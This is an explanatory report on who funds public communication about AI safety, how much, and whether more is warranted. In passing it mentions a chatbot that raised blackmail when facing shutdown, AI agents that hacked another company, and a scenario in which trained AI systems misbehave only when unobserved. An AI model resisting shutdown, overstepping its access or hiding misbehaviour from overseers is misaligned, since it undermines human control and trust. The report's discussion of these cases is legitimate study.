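# Funding public communication about AI safety: education, journalism, fiction and answers to AI hype

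## Public-facing AI safety work and how it is supposed to have an effect

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has chapters on harms as varied as cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, unreliable systems, effects on the labour market and the loss of human control over AI. Many people in the field worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They expect it to come from superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything.

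Much of the field's output is for researchers and officials, but public-facing communication is for people outside the field. Its most familiar form is probably the explainer video. In 2025 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, launched a video programme called AI in Context. Its first long video, about the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, had 8.9 million views by the end of the year. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank, has a podcast. In one episode, *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and “Writing Doom”* (2024), a filmmaker talks about using humour in a film on AI risk. The best-known book is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for the claim in its title. Journalists also cover this work. For *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post story that ran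 in The Philadelphia Inquirer, a reporter watched people who normally post about romance novels and tech tips take advice on how to talk about rogue AI.

Fiction is a smaller part of this work. In Suzy Shepherd's short film *Seat at the Table*, a girl visits her father's AI company, befriends its flagship system and begins to doubt that her father can control it. Advertising is newer and much more expensive. In February 2026, FLI launched Protect What's Human, a campaign with a budget of up to $8 million that started in five states (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). The ad text in the announcement is about hands, honest work and teaching a son right from wrong. It doesn't mention extinction, and neither does a fair amount of the other work that AI safety groups fund.

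### Who pays

Six funders come up again and again.

- Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the philanthropy of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its AI fund supports technical safety research, governance work and "capacity building", according to Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*.
- Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where panels of recommenders judge the applications.
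- FLI, which dates from 2014, makes its own material and also pays other people to make it, through what it calls a digital media accelerator.
- Manifund is a platform where donors fund projects that people post there. AI safety videos have been among its most popular projects, according to Austin and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*
- BlueDot runs introductory courses on AI safety and has lately begun to make small grants to creators, which it describes in *AI safety comms work that I would be excited to see*.
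- The Long-Term Future Fund has made small grants to individuals and new projects since 2017. Its managers are now shutting it down, for reasons they give in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Its parent, EA Funds, has opened a Transformative AI Fund for similar early-stage work, with technical safety and governance as the main focus.

### From explainer channels to cinema ads

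For years, only a few people made videos and websites about AI safety for the public. BlueDot notes that Rob Miles explained safety research on YouTube and Nicky Case made illustrated explainers, both with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. The large sums went to groups that urged elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy tech donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these groups over roughly a decade. The groups trained people who then found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

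Two statements in 2023 brought AI safety to a wider public. In March the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter that asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of leading AI companies and some of the most cited researchers in the field signed it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund still quotes it to applicants.

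Advocates' official successes in this period did not hold up well. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, from November 2025, reports that the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI and that the European Union was preparing to dilute and delay its AI Act. Transformer is a news site about AI, and its publisher also runs the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists. Some campaigners concluded that a broader base of support would be useful, because a change of government can undo what insiders have won. An organiser at the protest group PauseAI US, who came from environmental policy, told Transformer that climate campaigners had learned not to let industry set the narrative.

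The shift to mass audiences came quickly after that. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute was still running a contest with $70,000 in prizes for creative work about superintelligence. By March 2026 it had signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) together with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Early that year the Frame Fellowship gave its first group of content creators eight weeks of training and support. They produced more than 260 pieces with an estimated 7 million views, according to Frame's *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. In July nearly 60 more creators moved into a converted Berkeley hotel for a month-long bootcamp, which Transformer covered in *Plz Don’t Kill Us*.

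Public attention surged in September 2026. By October the warnings were familiar enough for a Fortune commentary, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026), to argue that talk of extinction also advertises the technology's power. This is an accusation of AI hype, meaning claims about AI's powers, benefits or inevitability that go beyond the evidence. In November the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, launched a campaign with a film for cinemas and outdoor advertising in New York.

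### The causal chain

A theory of change is the stated chain of steps by which a project is expected to reach its goal. For most public-facing work on AI safety it goes roughly like this:

1. A funder pays someone to make content.
2. People watch, read or hear it.
3. Some of them change their beliefs about AI, or give the issue more weight than they did before.
4. Officials notice, through polls, letters, votes or the press.
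5. Officials change policy.

FLI is spending $1.2 million on television, streaming and online ads in North Carolina, with the ultimate aim of influencing state lawmakers, according to Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what’s human* (2026). The ads are meant to work through the public, since viewers may contact their legislators. Legislators may also see the ads themselves, and the campaign has received news coverage.

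Money buys content fairly reliably, but it buys attention much less reliably. The videos that ControlAI, a British non-profit, released on its own channel in 2025 and early 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total, while one video it paid an established YouTuber to make with it had 1.6 million. A video's title can also affect how many people watch it. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, told The Philadelphia Inquirer about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the possibility of blackmail. The video flopped until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and it went on to get 10 million views. This is an example of framing, which means presenting an issue through one of its aspects, and the one-word change seems to have made the video a hit.

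The third step contains two different changes, the first of which is in what people believe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development goes on unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it, and the people who knew least about the subject beforehand shifted most. So a talk can change beliefs, at least on the day. But this audience had chosen to come, and half of them already put the risk at 50% or higher. The result is therefore little evidence of how a 30-second ad at halftime of a football game would affect someone who sees it.

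The other change is in salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Someone can believe that AI might end humanity and still base their vote on petrol prices. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI, behind jobs and human relationships. A campaign can therefore persuade people that a risk is real without making it more salient. Ads about children and chatbots, on the other hand, may make people care more about AI regulation without changing anyone's mind about extinction.

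*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to mobilise the public over AI risk, discusses how an issue's salience reaches officials. It cites campaigns on civil rights, climate and guns that put their issues on the political agenda, and nearly 300 American interest groups that scholars credit with a measurable policy outcome since 1945. The second figure counts only successes, so it doesn't show how many groups campaigned just as hard and achieved nothing. Media coverage also influences which issues officials attend to, an effect that political scientists call agenda-setting, and it can do this without any change in public opinion.

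Even an official who notices may not act. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes four levels of commitment among policymakers: being aware that serious people see a big problem, being convinced of it, pushing for safety, and continuing to push even when doing so hurts them or leaves them isolated. Public pressure plausibly helps more at the upper levels than at the lower ones, because an expert briefing can convince a senator, but voters who care about the issue give the senator a reason to take political risks for it.

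At every step, the effect that matters is the counterfactual one, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant or the message. This is easy to forget when the numbers are large. AI in Context's video about *AI 2027* got 8.9 million views, far more than usual, but the BBC World Service also made a video about the scenario that did far better than usual, so some of those views probably came from people who would have heard about it anyway.

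Content can also have an effect by recruiting people, without changing public opinion. A viewer gets interested, takes a course, and ends up working on AI safety. BlueDot puts attracting talent first when it lists what communication is for, and a careers organisation like 80,000 Hours has obvious reasons to care about it. This route needs very few people. If a video reaches 3,000 computer science students and four of them become good safety researchers, it may have been an excellent use of money, even though the effect would not show up in a poll.

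The Berkeley bootcamp's organisers told Transformer they also hoped some of their creators would become famous, so that the field could call on them later if needed.

### Informing, persuading and recruiting

People who make and fund this work tend to call it "awareness" or "outreach", words that cover three aims: informing people so that they understand something new, persuading them to hold a particular view or act on it, and recruiting them. A single video may do a little of each, but a funder who wants to know whether it worked has to choose which aim to judge it by.

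Work meant to inform should be judged by how well its audience understands the issue, and a well-informed viewer may come away less worried. Hank Green, one of YouTube's best-known science presenters, made a paid post with ControlAI for the channel SciShow. Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the post was meant to expose viewers to a variety of views on AI, and that his own view leans toward "it's silly to think AI would kill us". If viewers came to understand the dispute well and agreed with Green, the post would succeed as education but do less for ControlAI, which paid for it and wants people to take the danger seriously.

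The natural way to measure persuasion is by the change in belief, salience or behaviour compared with similar people who never saw the message. MIRI's cinema film illustrates how persuading people can differ from informing them. A user of the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, complained that the film never defines superintelligence or explains why it would threaten anyone, so viewers learn only that extinction would be bad, which they already knew. Another user replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know the idea that AI could kill everyone. If so, the film needs to explain less. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, gives sourced evidence, beginning with an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company. Neither user could tell just by watching the film whether it persuades people, since that is an empirical question. How well it informs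 them depends on how many go on to visit the site.

The measure of successful recruitment is how many suitable people enter the field who would otherwise have done something else. Audience size is almost irrelevant. 80,000 Hours has tried to compare the value of an hour spent watching its videos with that of an hour spent reading its website. Viewers are less likely to be the sort of people it is looking for and are probably less engaged, but they are also less likely to have found the organisation on their own. Its estimates of the value of a viewing hour range from a third to one three-hundredth of a reading hour, which is too wide a range to tell yet how well the videos recruit.

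Views are easy to count, so people tend to use them to measure success at all three aims. One organiser of the Berkeley bootcamp hoped for more "views per dollar" than advertising would have bought. But the most viewed video on the bootcamp's feed was a sketch about a woman who has texted her ex-boyfriend. It served none of the three aims unless it built an audience that its maker later talks to about AI, which is what the organisers hoped would happen. Another popular video, with over 6 million views, debunked false claims about how much water data centres use. It informed people about AI, though not about its dangers.

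Filmmakers have an even harder time getting evidence of their impact. Shepherd asks people to show *Seat at the Table* to friends who know little about AI and report back, because such anecdotes were the most useful evidence about the previous film.

When 80,000 Hours published the results of its first two long videos, a reader from animal advocacy asked what goal the team was evaluating them against. The reader wrote that the views and watch time looked great if the goal was awareness. If the goal was public discussion, the reader added, the videos should ask people to comment, and if it was calls to elected representatives, both the content and the closing request would have to change. The team replied that it had not yet worked out an end metric and did not know how much impact it was having.

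## How much money goes to public communication

Identifiable grants for public communication about AI safety total about $32 million, a little over 1% of all recorded philanthropy in the field. Both numbers are rough, mainly because funders seldom file a grant under "communication". Coefficient Giving, for instance, paid for several years of YouTube animation out of its capacity-building budget. Any estimate therefore depends on which recipients one counts.

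### How Trace classifies grants

The most useful source is Trace, Manifund's public database of AI safety grants. According to *Announcing Trace*, at launch it covered $2.8 billion in more than 4,500 grants, made since 2003 by over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients. Manifund's staff built it because they often needed to look up how much money an organisation had raised, and when.

Most of the data comes from programs that regularly copy funders' own grant lists. Manifund adds American tax filings, disclosures by recipients and an older database by Vipul Naik, who asked it to warn users that some of his data is preliminary. Where a fund doesn't report its donations, Manifund enters a best guess and marks it as an estimate. Some of these estimates are large. Trace lists $47 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, but only 9% of that is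 itemised, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The database doesn't show whether any of the other 91% paid for videos or journalism.

Each grant also has a tag for its cause area. AI assigns most of the tags, and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate. Grants to the same organisation can have different tags, as with the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which runs fellowships and grants that place reporters in newsrooms to cover AI. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* tags an $807,000 grant from Jaan Tallinn in September 2026 as "Training pipelines", but tags donations that individuals made through Manifund's own site as "Advocacy". A search of Trace for advocacy grants would find a $50 donation to Tarbell but miss Tallinn's $807,000 grant.

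Both tags have some basis, since Tarbell does train people and some of its donors presumably hope that more reporting will lead to better policy. But most of what Tarbell pays for ends up as articles that the public reads, so it makes sense to count it as public communication. This decision matters more than all the others combined, because Tarbell has received far more money than anyone else.

### The known grants

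| Recipient | Work | Amount | Period | Main funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Fellowships and grants for reporters | $25,993,457 | 2022–26 | Coefficient Giving (89%) |
| Rational Animations | Animated YouTube videos | About $4.27 million | 2021–24 | Coefficient Giving (all) |
| HITRECORD | Media production | $1 million | 2025 | Future of Life Institute |
| Rob Miles | YouTube videos | About $300,000 (unconfirmed) | Three years | Long-Term Future Fund |
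| Creators with BlueDot grants | Videos and other content | Over $200,000 | Six months | BlueDot |
| **Total** | | **About $31.8 million** | | |

Rational Animations got its money in three rounds from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The first was two grants totalling $285,000 in November 2021. The second was $1 million in May 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Rational Animations*. The third, in 2024, was €2.74 million, or about $2.98 million, to be spent over two years. All of these grants were for videos about rationality, effective altruism and "transformative technology" as well as AI, so the total of $4.27 million overstates what went to AI. The 2021 money came from a call for outreach projects that would enlarge the community of people working on global catastrophic risks, so Open Philanthropy was at first paying for recruitment, and any effect on general public opinion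 was secondary.

FLI made eight grants in 2025, totalling $7.08 million, according to Manifund. The $1 million for HITRECORD, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's media company, was 14% of that. The table excludes FLI's grants to creators through its digital media accelerator, because FLI doesn't publish their size. It also excludes FLI's spending on its own advertising. The budget for Protect What's Human, up to $8 million, is larger than all eight grants combined.

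Grants to individual creators are tiny by comparison. BlueDot wants to triple its creator funding by the end of the year, which would bring it to about $600,000. Its grants for all purposes had reached $9.15 million by 1 November 2026. Bergal, Zhang and the other managers of the Long-Term Future Fund list 327 grants worth $12.16 million, an average of about $37,000, in a payout report that runs to April 2023. Fifty-two of the recipients, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants, and a few of them may be creators.

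Tarbell received 82% of the total, and Tarbell and Rational Animations together received 95%. Coefficient Giving provided about $27.4 million, or 86%. That share understates its role because it excludes the $25.6 million in general support that Coefficient gave BlueDot in 2025.

Manifund lists eleven funders for Tarbell, but Coefficient and Tallinn gave 97% of the money. The EA Infrastructure Fund and FLI gave most of the rest, and the other seven gave $39,193 in total. Coefficient's and Tallinn's money is also becoming harder to separate. Tallinn used to be the only funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds, but in 2026 Moskovitz, Coefficient's main backer, provided $29.0 million of the $63.1 million in the fund's main round. If Moskovitz lost interest in public communication, or if Coefficient's staff decided that Tarbell wasn't working, most of the money in the table would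 have no obvious replacement.

Tarbell is about to become a funder itself. It has pledged to spend $10 million on mainstream and independent coverage of AI by the end of 2027 (Tani 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). Any of that money that comes from grants Tarbell has already received isn't new, and adding the newsrooms' grants to Tarbell's would count it twice.

### The share of AI safety philanthropy

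Dividing $31.8 million by the $2.8 billion in Trace gives 1.1%. Different decisions about what to include change the answer as follows.

| What counts as public communication | Amount | Share of $2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The table without Tarbell, treated as training | $5.8 million | 0.2% |
| The whole table | $31.8 million | 1.1% |
| The same, plus grants to Kurzgesagt | $36.5 million | 1.3% |
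| The same, plus FLI's advertising campaign at full budget | $44.5 million | 1.6% |

Kurzgesagt is a German channel that makes animated science videos. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support* lists $3 million in funding for the channel from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and $1.7 million in 2023. Most of the channel's videos have nothing to do with AI, so counting all $4.7 million probably overstates the funding for communication about AI safety.

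Even the highest of these figures is probably too low, because many organisations do some communication alongside other work and receive general grants that cover both. 80,000 Hours has a video team as well as a careers service, and MIRI, which made the cinema film, started as a research institute. The table doesn't include their communication budgets. For the true share to be 5%, grants like these would have to include about $95 million of communication spending, more than twice the highest total identified so far. The true share could plausibly be 2% or 3%, but 10% would be surprising.

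The records also omit some research grants, and counting them would lower public communication's share of the funding. The largest known omission is Coefficient's $160 million grant in July 2026 to Resolution, a research organisation. According to Manifund, Coefficient's public grants database doesn't include this grant or one of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy. The Resolution grant is five times as large as all the public communication funding in the table.

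An estimate for 2025 alone gives a similar result. The funders in Manifund's bulletin gave about $566 million to AI safety that year, and FLI's grants bring the total to $573 million. If Tarbell's money arrived evenly over five years, which it probably didn't, Tarbell received $5.2 million in 2025. Adding half of Rational Animations' two-year grant and the $1 million for HITRECORD makes $7.7 million, or 1.3% of the total.

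The 2026 estimates in Manifund's bulletin add up to about $1.85 billion, more than three times the 2025 total. Some of this is counted twice, because part of Coefficient's money goes to other funders on the list. The total also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. As of 1 November, the foundation had not published a list of its grants in this area. If the total is about right, public communication would have needed roughly $24 million in 2026 to keep its share.

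### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, regards the same philanthropy as funding for propaganda. In November 2025 he wrote on X that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" had produced Americans' distrust of AI, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). By his account, the money came from billionaires in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into AI risk. As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

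Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has spent years mapping organisations concerned with existential risk. She explained the sum in a post on X, quoted on the bookmarks page *Test Information Space*. She added FLI's $665 million to each of two earlier totals from public data, $500 million and $883 million, neither of which included it. This gave her about $1.1 billion or $1.5 billion, hence "over $1 Billion". But the $665 million was a gift of cryptocurrency that FLI received in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. It measures FLI's funds rather than its spending, and FLI's grants in 2025 were about 1% of that amount. The rest of the total covers research on existential risk as well as efforts to warn people about it.

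In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a new map with a total of $2.879 billion, which includes projected funding, transfers between organisations, and research. Transfers inflate a total in the same way as Tarbell's regranting would. If Coefficient gives $1 million to BlueDot and BlueDot passes $100,000 of it to a video maker, adding up both grants gives $1.1 million, although Coefficient gave only $1 million. Still, the total is within 3% of the $2.8 billion in Trace. Some of that agreement must be luck, since the two totals don't count the same things. But it suggests that the field and its best-known critic, who disagree about what the funding buys, roughly agree on its size.

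Some hostile estimates are much larger. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, put the spending of a network centred on Coefficient Giving at $5.9 billion, with another $37.8 billion pledged. The New York Post reported these figures, and *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, called the result deceptive. The $5.9 billion is twice the total in Trace. AI safety is only one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient supports, so a total that large very likely includes a lot of money for other causes.

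Sacks's accusation can be true only if the $1 billion paid for public persuasion. Identifiable spending on public communication, even with FLI's later advertising campaign included, amounts to 3% to 4.5% of that sum, and the largest part went to journalists. The poll is also weak evidence for the accusation, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides how much donors give to AI safety. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a blog about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, "rather than existential risk". If donors had created the public's distrust, one would expect the public to share more of the donors' own fears.

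A stronger version of the accusation is that the field also influences the public indirectly. Think tanks brief reporters, research on dangerous behaviour in AI systems makes headlines, and people who trained on philanthropic money now work in government and at AI companies. All of this may shape what the public hears about AI, but none of it would be listed as communication in a grants database. The figure of a few percent therefore covers only direct spending on public communication, and the field's total influence on public debate is surely greater than that.

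Weiss-Blatt also told readers that the ecosystem is not a grassroots movement but "a top down one". Adelstein called the reality "more fragmented and less sinister", and hundreds of groups can use similar language without coordinating. But for public communication, the grant records support at least the "top down" part of Weiss-Blatt's claim, because one philanthropy supplied 86% of the known money. Groups that depend on the same funder have a reason to avoid upsetting it, even if they never talk to each other.

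### After Anthropic's stock market listing

Much more money may be coming. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised more than $80 billion in the largest listing ever, according to a New York Times story quoted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Moskovitz was one of the company's first investors, and the newspaper expected his stake to be worth billions. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity and that the company has pledged 5% of its shares.

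The company's pledge depends on stockholder approval, and the October announcement gave no date for a vote and no details of who would govern the fund, as The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026) pointed out. That site, which is run by machines, valued the 5% at $48.25 billion, based on the last price private investors had paid. This would be 26 times the total AI safety funders expected to give in 2026. But the 5% is in shares, whose price can fall, and a "Public Benefit Fund" could spend its money on many things besides AI safety.

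Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects wealth from AI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. This projection assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, as Stan (2026) noted in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. It also covers giving to every cause. If 5% of it, an arbitrary figure, went to AI safety, the field would get another $2 billion a year, slightly more than all the funding it expected for 2026. If public communication kept its 1.1% share, it would gain $22 million a year, about two-thirds of what all the recipients in the table have received since 2021.

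Funding had started to exceed expectations even before the listing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which part-time evaluators advise several donors at once, first expected to move $15–25 million in its opening round but later raised its estimate to about $45 million, according to Manifund.

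Communication may not get its share of the increase, so total funding could double without much change for people who make videos. Coefficient's open call for capacity-building projects includes media, but the OpenAI Foundation's work on what it calls AI resilience focuses on biology, cybersecurity, the safety of models and AI's effects on young people. Communication isn't a main focus of the Transformative AI Fund either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has become more careful about public messages, and its grant-making arm says it won't recommend work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI.

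A crash in the value of AI companies could hit the new donors and the old ones at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One commenter got an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz already have a lot of their wealth in AI. If so, a thousand newly rich Anthropic employees would add to the number of donors without making the funding much more secure. Another commenter thought this might not matter, because safety funding would be worth much less in a world where AI had stalled.

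Public communication has the added problem of how its funding looks. Some critics already say that warnings about extinction help to sell AI, and they could easily say the same of warnings that Anthropic's shareholders had paid for. Others dislike the donors themselves. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026), a journalist complains that the listing has made billionaires and multimillionaires of employees who are effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement.

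Funders have begun to respond to concerns about independence. Coefficient said in October 2026 that when it invests in AI companies, the equity goes by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its work on AI policy stays free of any financial interest in those companies. The Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety work in Europe and Asia, is stricter and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, according to Manifund. If Berger's projection is roughly right, Astralis will forgo a lot of money under that policy.

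## Why funders held back, and the case for giving more

The argument that AI safety funders should spend more on public communication has four premises:

1. The public is a very large audience, and it influences what governments do about AI.
2. Funders spend little on reaching it.
3. Communication can change public attitudes to AI.
4. Changed attitudes make good policy more likely.

The conclusion is that funders should move money into public communication, or at least give it more of whatever comes next.

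The second premise is the most secure, because identifiable communication grants come to between 1% and 2% of the field's philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team alone made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a notice for people who want to train there as grantmakers. That is more than four times what all the known recipients of communication grants have received since 2021. Staff numbers are also lopsided, with about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI safety, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. That piece is by the head of a think tank that does advocacy, who discloses this and complains that funders treat a repeated message as redundant. But many advocates spend their time on officials, so the ratio is weak evidence about work for the public.

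The third and fourth premises are less certain. Public campaigns on other issues have usually had modest effects on opinion, and political scientists disagree about how much opinion affects policy.

### The public, policymakers and AI company staff

Effective altruists often compare causes by scale, neglectedness (how little money and labour they receive relative to their importance) and tractability (how much difference extra effort would make). In 2026 a contributor to an effective altruism forum used these criteria to compare audiences for communication about AI safety.

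| Audience | Scale | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | High, but mostly through policymakers | High | Uncertain |
| Policymakers and regulators | High and direct | Medium | Medium to high, given access |
| Staff at AI companies | Very high per person | Low | Low |

These ratings are one person's judgement. The author looked for a rigorous comparison, found none, and suggested that someone produce one by mapping what the field spends on each audience and interviewing a few experts.

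A few hundred people at AI companies make the decisions that matter most, but the author thinks they already know the arguments and that competition keeps them from acting on what they know. Policymakers respond to evidence and personal relationships, but meetings with them are hard to get, and industry lobbyists want those meetings too. The public is easy to inform, but nobody knows how much a better-informed public changes what governments do. The author still thinks the public is probably the most underrated of the three audiences.

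The table treats the audiences as alternatives, although the public matters largely as a way of influencing policymakers. Public pressure and expert briefings also depend on each other, since worried voters may get a useless law if nobody has briefed the minister. The value of spending on one audience therefore depends on how much the field has already spent on the other. The field has spent mostly on elites for a decade, which is a reason to spend more on the public now.

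### What people in the field say is missing

In mid-2025 BlueDot talked to about 30 people in AI safety, mainly in the UK, from think tanks, policy research groups and grassroots campaigns. Almost every organisation wanted more public-facing advocacy. Most Britons worry about AI and support regulating it, but far fewer consider it a priority, so politicians have little to gain from acting. Most of those BlueDot spoke to thought more public support would help even if it wasn't tied to a specific policy, and some advised against rallying people behind narrow policies.

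They disagreed sharply about the obvious narrow policy, a British AI bill. Some saw a rare opportunity, while others thought a weak bill would waste political capital or cause the government's AI Security Institute to lose its privileged access to companies' models. Coordination was also poor. One group might pay for expensive polling that other groups never heard about, and one person said that incompatible demands made it easier for the government to do nothing.

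People who work on advocacy probably want more of it, so their near-unanimity isn't very strong evidence. The complaints about coordination are more informative, because they don't reflect well on the people making them.

A second set of interviews was less encouraging about how well the field would use extra money. With a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a researcher interviewed 31 representatives of organisations that work on existential risk, most of them on AI. Many couldn't give a clear theory of change for their communication. A large number described their audience as more or less any intelligent adult with a decent education. Untrained staff with other jobs often handled communication, and they tested their wording on friends and family.

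Money was part of the reason. Several organisations wanted focus groups, surveys and follow-up studies but dropped them because they didn't have the time or couldn't pay for the staff. A smaller group of interviewees thought the problem was how little the field communicated, rather than the quality of what it produced. Together, the interviews make a clearer case for funding audience research than for funding more videos. An organisation that doesn't know whom it wants to reach will probably waste a larger budget, though it may need some money to work that out.

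### Results are hard to measure

Oliver Habryka, then a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, had to rely on guesswork when he explained a $60,000 grant for Rob Miles's videos in *Long-Term Future Fund September 2020 grants* (2020). Average views had risen from about 20,000 to around 100,000 since an earlier grant, but Habryka was very unsure how much engagement those views represented. He wouldn't have been surprised if more than 15% of the people who discovered AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) that year had found it through Miles.

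Other grants seem to have gone worse. Someone who helped run the fund later wrote that it had made only a few speculative advocacy grants and that, judging by progress reports, they had rarely worked out. The fund also paid for some evaluation of its past grants and was unhappy with the results.

Research grants have much the same problem. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, writes in *Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on* that he has no spreadsheet for estimating how much a grant reduces catastrophic risk, and that he wouldn't trust one if he did. He relies on intuition instead. Experts can judge a paper by reading it, whereas judging a video requires measuring its effect on viewers. But testing a message on a thousand people is far easier than finding out whether a research agenda will prevent a catastrophe. The difficulty of measuring impact is therefore a weak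 reason to prefer research, though it is a good reason to include an evaluation budget in communication grants.

### Simple messages can leave people with the wrong idea

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, worried more specifically that people who had learned that AI is dangerous, but not how, would stop worrying while the systems were still dangerous. In the scenario he describes in Karnofsky (2023), *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, companies respond to some alarming incidents by training their systems to stop misbehaving. The incidents become rarer and people conclude that the problem is solved, but the training has taught the systems to misbehave only when nobody will notice or nobody can stop them.

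Karnofsky therefore asks communicators to aim to leave listeners able to defend a reasonable position in a detailed argument. Coefficient Giving sets a similar standard for the books, videos and podcasts it will fund through its open call for applications, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. It asks for "thoughtful evidence-based discussion", and one of its examples is a documentary that presents the case for and against the possibility of scheming AI systems.

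This restricts what funders should pay for, but Karnofsky did not think it was a reason to fund nothing. He wrote the piece to encourage people to spread messages, including through conversations with friends and posts on social media. Cathy Rogers, a research consultant who co-wrote a Social Change Lab report on social movements and AI, told Transformer that many people on the technical and policy side underestimate the public's ability to follow complex topics. She may be right about ability, but a detailed understanding takes hours to acquire, and most people will not spend that long on it.

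### Attention could speed up AI or polarise the issue

Karnofsky also describes how a warning can backfire. Suppose you tell a friend that AI could soon be extremely powerful and that rushing to build it is dangerous. The first idea is easier to grasp, so your friend accepts only that one and sets out to help the right country build powerful AI first. Karnofsky says he has seen something like this happen in several significant cases, but gives no examples. He worries most about people in and around government, especially those in national security, who are used to thinking about staying ahead of other countries.

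He mentions, and rejects, the stronger view that raising awareness of AI's dangers had so far done more harm than good by attracting investment. This view has become less relevant, since global investment in AI had reached about $250 billion by 2024 and an explainer video is unlikely to add much to that. The risk of encouraging a national race remains more relevant, because a government can know how powerful AI is and still be undecided about whether to race.

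Habryka raised a related possibility, that Miles's videos could do harm by successfully recruiting people to the field. Fast growth might be bad if newcomers spread bad ideas or made it harder to coordinate. He put the chance of this at 5% or more and made the grant anyway.

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, makes the fullest case against seeking public support in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. Leicht argues that a popular movement needs a simple, stable demand, and that AI safety doesn't have one. A campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4, or for rules that apply above a fixed amount of training compute, would have become unworkable as the technology changed. AI safety also has no visible measure of success, because nobody can see the risk of extinction go down. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to speed limits because the number of deaths was visible to everyone.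 Leicht expects other causes with more popular appeal, such as jobs, the environment and dislike of tech companies, to take over the movement.

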